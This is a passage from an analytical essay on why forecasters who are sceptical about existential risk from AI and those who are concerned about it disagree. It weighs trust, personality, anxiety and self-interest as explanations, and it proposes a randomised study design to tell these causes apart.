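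The concerned group's answers fit the second reason slightly better. Someone who simply followed the researchers would halve their own estimate, as Riley would. The median concerned participant would cut theirs by about three-quarters, from 25% to 6%, perhaps because they thought only a major advance in alignment would make these researchers reconsider. But this is weak evidence, since the researchers' estimates might fall by more than half. The sceptics' answers fit either reason, because their estimates would rise about tenfold if the superforecasters' rose twelvefold.

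Rosenberg and colleagues take the camps' distrust of each other's reasoning as evidence that they disagree about more than AI. But a disagreement about AI alone could produce the same distrust. If Claire is right, Riley's estimate is too high by a factor of hundreds of millions, so anyone who agrees with Riley will seem unreliable to Claire. Riley can draw a similar conclusion about Claire. Neither can appeal to a better forecasting record, because *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

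We also can't tell from these answers how much trust contributed to the original estimates, because the answers measure what people expected to learn by 2030. Someone who took their whole view of AI from a respected teacher ten years ago might expect to learn nothing more from that teacher. Trust can also keep a group from changing its view, if every member waits for the others to change first. Nine of the sceptics belonged to the same community of superforecasters whose opinion they were waiting for.

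### Conscientious sceptics?

During the collaboration, the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet more deadlines and communicate more by email. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned were more open to experience, a trait associated with an interest in new ideas. The report gives no personality scores for either camp, so both suggestions are untested.

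The sceptics' diligence has simpler explanations. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, or 80 hours in total, and the median sceptic worked exactly 80. They had also given the sceptics extra reading and sessions with experts. The concerned participants, many of whom worked on AI, may have been unusually busy in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. People generally become superforecasters by making and revising many forecasts, so superforecasters may be conscientious whatever they think about AI.

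Research on personality and AI has mostly measured opinions other than views on AI risk. *Attitudes towards AI* introduced a questionnaire that scores people on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, and used it to look for links with personality. A person who enjoys using AI but thinks it may kill everyone would be hard to place on that scale.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* comes closer, because it measured whether people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Among women, the less extraverted were more likely to see it that way, although earlier research had suggested that introverts view AI more forgivingly. Among men in the Serbian sample, the more conscientious were more likely to see it as a learning tool, which also went against earlier findings. A trait whose effect changes with the sample and the question is unlikely to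 explain a consistent difference of more than a hundredfold.

Conscientious people may also be harder to convince of predictions in general. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people rated how valid they found predictions about their own behaviour. Each extra point of conscientiousness lowered the rating by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, whatever the source of the prediction, so the expected difference between the two ends of the conscientiousness scale is only 0.9 points. The study was not about AI risk, and someone who doubts predictions in general should also doubt reassuring predictions about AI.

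Anxiety might also explain some of the gap. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, says that a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophic and a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce existential fears about AI. But the review is about distress, not probability estimates, and someone who puts the risk at 20% can be calmer than someone who puts it at 1%. Anxiety could also result from a high estimate that someone reached for other reasons. Low tolerance of uncertainty might even make some people sceptics, if they dismiss the risk to avoid the discomfort of an open question about human survival, though nobody seems to have tested this.

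Personality is an alternative explanation to background beliefs only if it affects risk estimates among people who share those beliefs. If openness leads someone to enjoy thought experiments, and that makes them trust long theoretical arguments, then their background belief about such arguments still explains their estimate, and personality explains why they hold that belief.

### Motives on both sides

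One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary attributed the disagreement partly to self-interest. If AI safety researchers are right, the commenter argued, they are among the most important people in history, and stories about the end of the world offer a "quasi-religious sense of meaning". The commenter thought superforecasters also had something to lose by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%, but much less.

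Superforecasters have reputations to protect, which they earned partly by resisting dramatic predictions. These sceptics had also already defended low estimates in writing, so moving to 2% would mean accepting that they had been wrong by a factor of 20. Blake accused the concerned of spending "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", but superforecasters are a close-knit community too.

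*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI companies. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers who write one for their own system may be trying to demonstrate that it is safe rather than to find out whether it is. The paper also describes overconfidence and groupthink as likely to affect these arguments, and considers ways to challenge them. Arguments by campaigners who set out to make the strongest possible case for danger need to be challenged in the same way.

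These are reasons to suspect bias, but they don't measure it. Recorded debates like those in *Why They Disagree* can't measure it either, since speakers may not give their real reasons. Some evidence counts against the simplest accusations:

- If commercial interest determined opinions, people in industry should complain most that safety work slows progress and wastes time. In Field's survey they agreed with this least, averaging 1.86 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. But fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry.
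- Amodei runs an AI company and has spoken of a 25% chance that things go really badly. A cynic could say that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. But if the desire for profit can explain high and low estimates equally well, it can't explain why people disagree.
- If the concerned needed the danger to be great, they should have resisted good news. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the collaboration and none raised them.
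- The sceptics were not looking for an excuse to ignore the subject. Gus called a 1% risk high, and Blake objected to the camps' names because Blake was also concerned about AI. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned to list caution about unlikely disasters among the best arguments for worry.

None of this rules out subtler bias. Someone can lower an estimate from 25% to 20% without giving up a career or a cause, and a sceptic can call a 1% risk alarming without acting on it.

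### A study that could separate the causes

In a better study, the organisers would invite people at random from several professions, including superforecasters, machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers and economists, without first asking for their estimates of AI risk. With about 200 people from each profession, they could reliably detect a correlation of 0.2 within that profession. They could then compare worried and sceptical superforecasters, who share a profession and often a social circle.

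The organisers would not mention AI in the first session. Participants would say how quickly they think societies change, how well institutions respond to danger, what motivates people and how much they trust long theoretical arguments. They would also take a personality test and list the communities they belong to. They would then forecast risks unrelated to AI, such as the death toll if a volcanic eruption ruined harvests for two years. A few questions with known answers, such as the chance of death by lightning, would show how each person uses small probabilities.

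Some weeks later, the same people would estimate the risk from AI and answer technical questions about it. To test trust, the organisers would give everyone the same new argument but randomly attribute it to a superforecaster, an alignment researcher or nobody. To test for social pressure, they would tell a random half that their estimates would be published under their names and promise the others anonymity.

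| Possible cause | What the study should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Estimates are much closer together than in 2023, with many people in the middle |
| Social circle | Estimates differ between communities even among people with the same outlook |
| Trust | The same argument has more effect when it seems to come from someone's own community |
| Personality | Traits predict estimates among people with the same outlook and social circle |
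| Social pressure | Named and anonymous estimates differ |
| Background beliefs | Outlook predicts estimates of AI risk and of unrelated risks within each profession |

Several of these results could appear together, and their relative sizes would show which causes matter most. The organisers could not randomly assign people a view of history, so a link between outlook and estimates might still have some other cause. They could learn more by following people who are about to start work in AI safety. People who are already worried when they start probably chose the job because of their views. If others become worried over the next few years, their colleagues or the work itself may have persuaded them.

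Random invitations would not guarantee a representative group, because people can refuse. Most of the researchers Field wrote to did not reply, and some superforecasters turned down the 2022 tournament. The organisers could reduce this problem by describing the first session only as a study of forecasting. People would then have no special reason to stay away because they find AI risk absurd, or to sign up because they worry about it.
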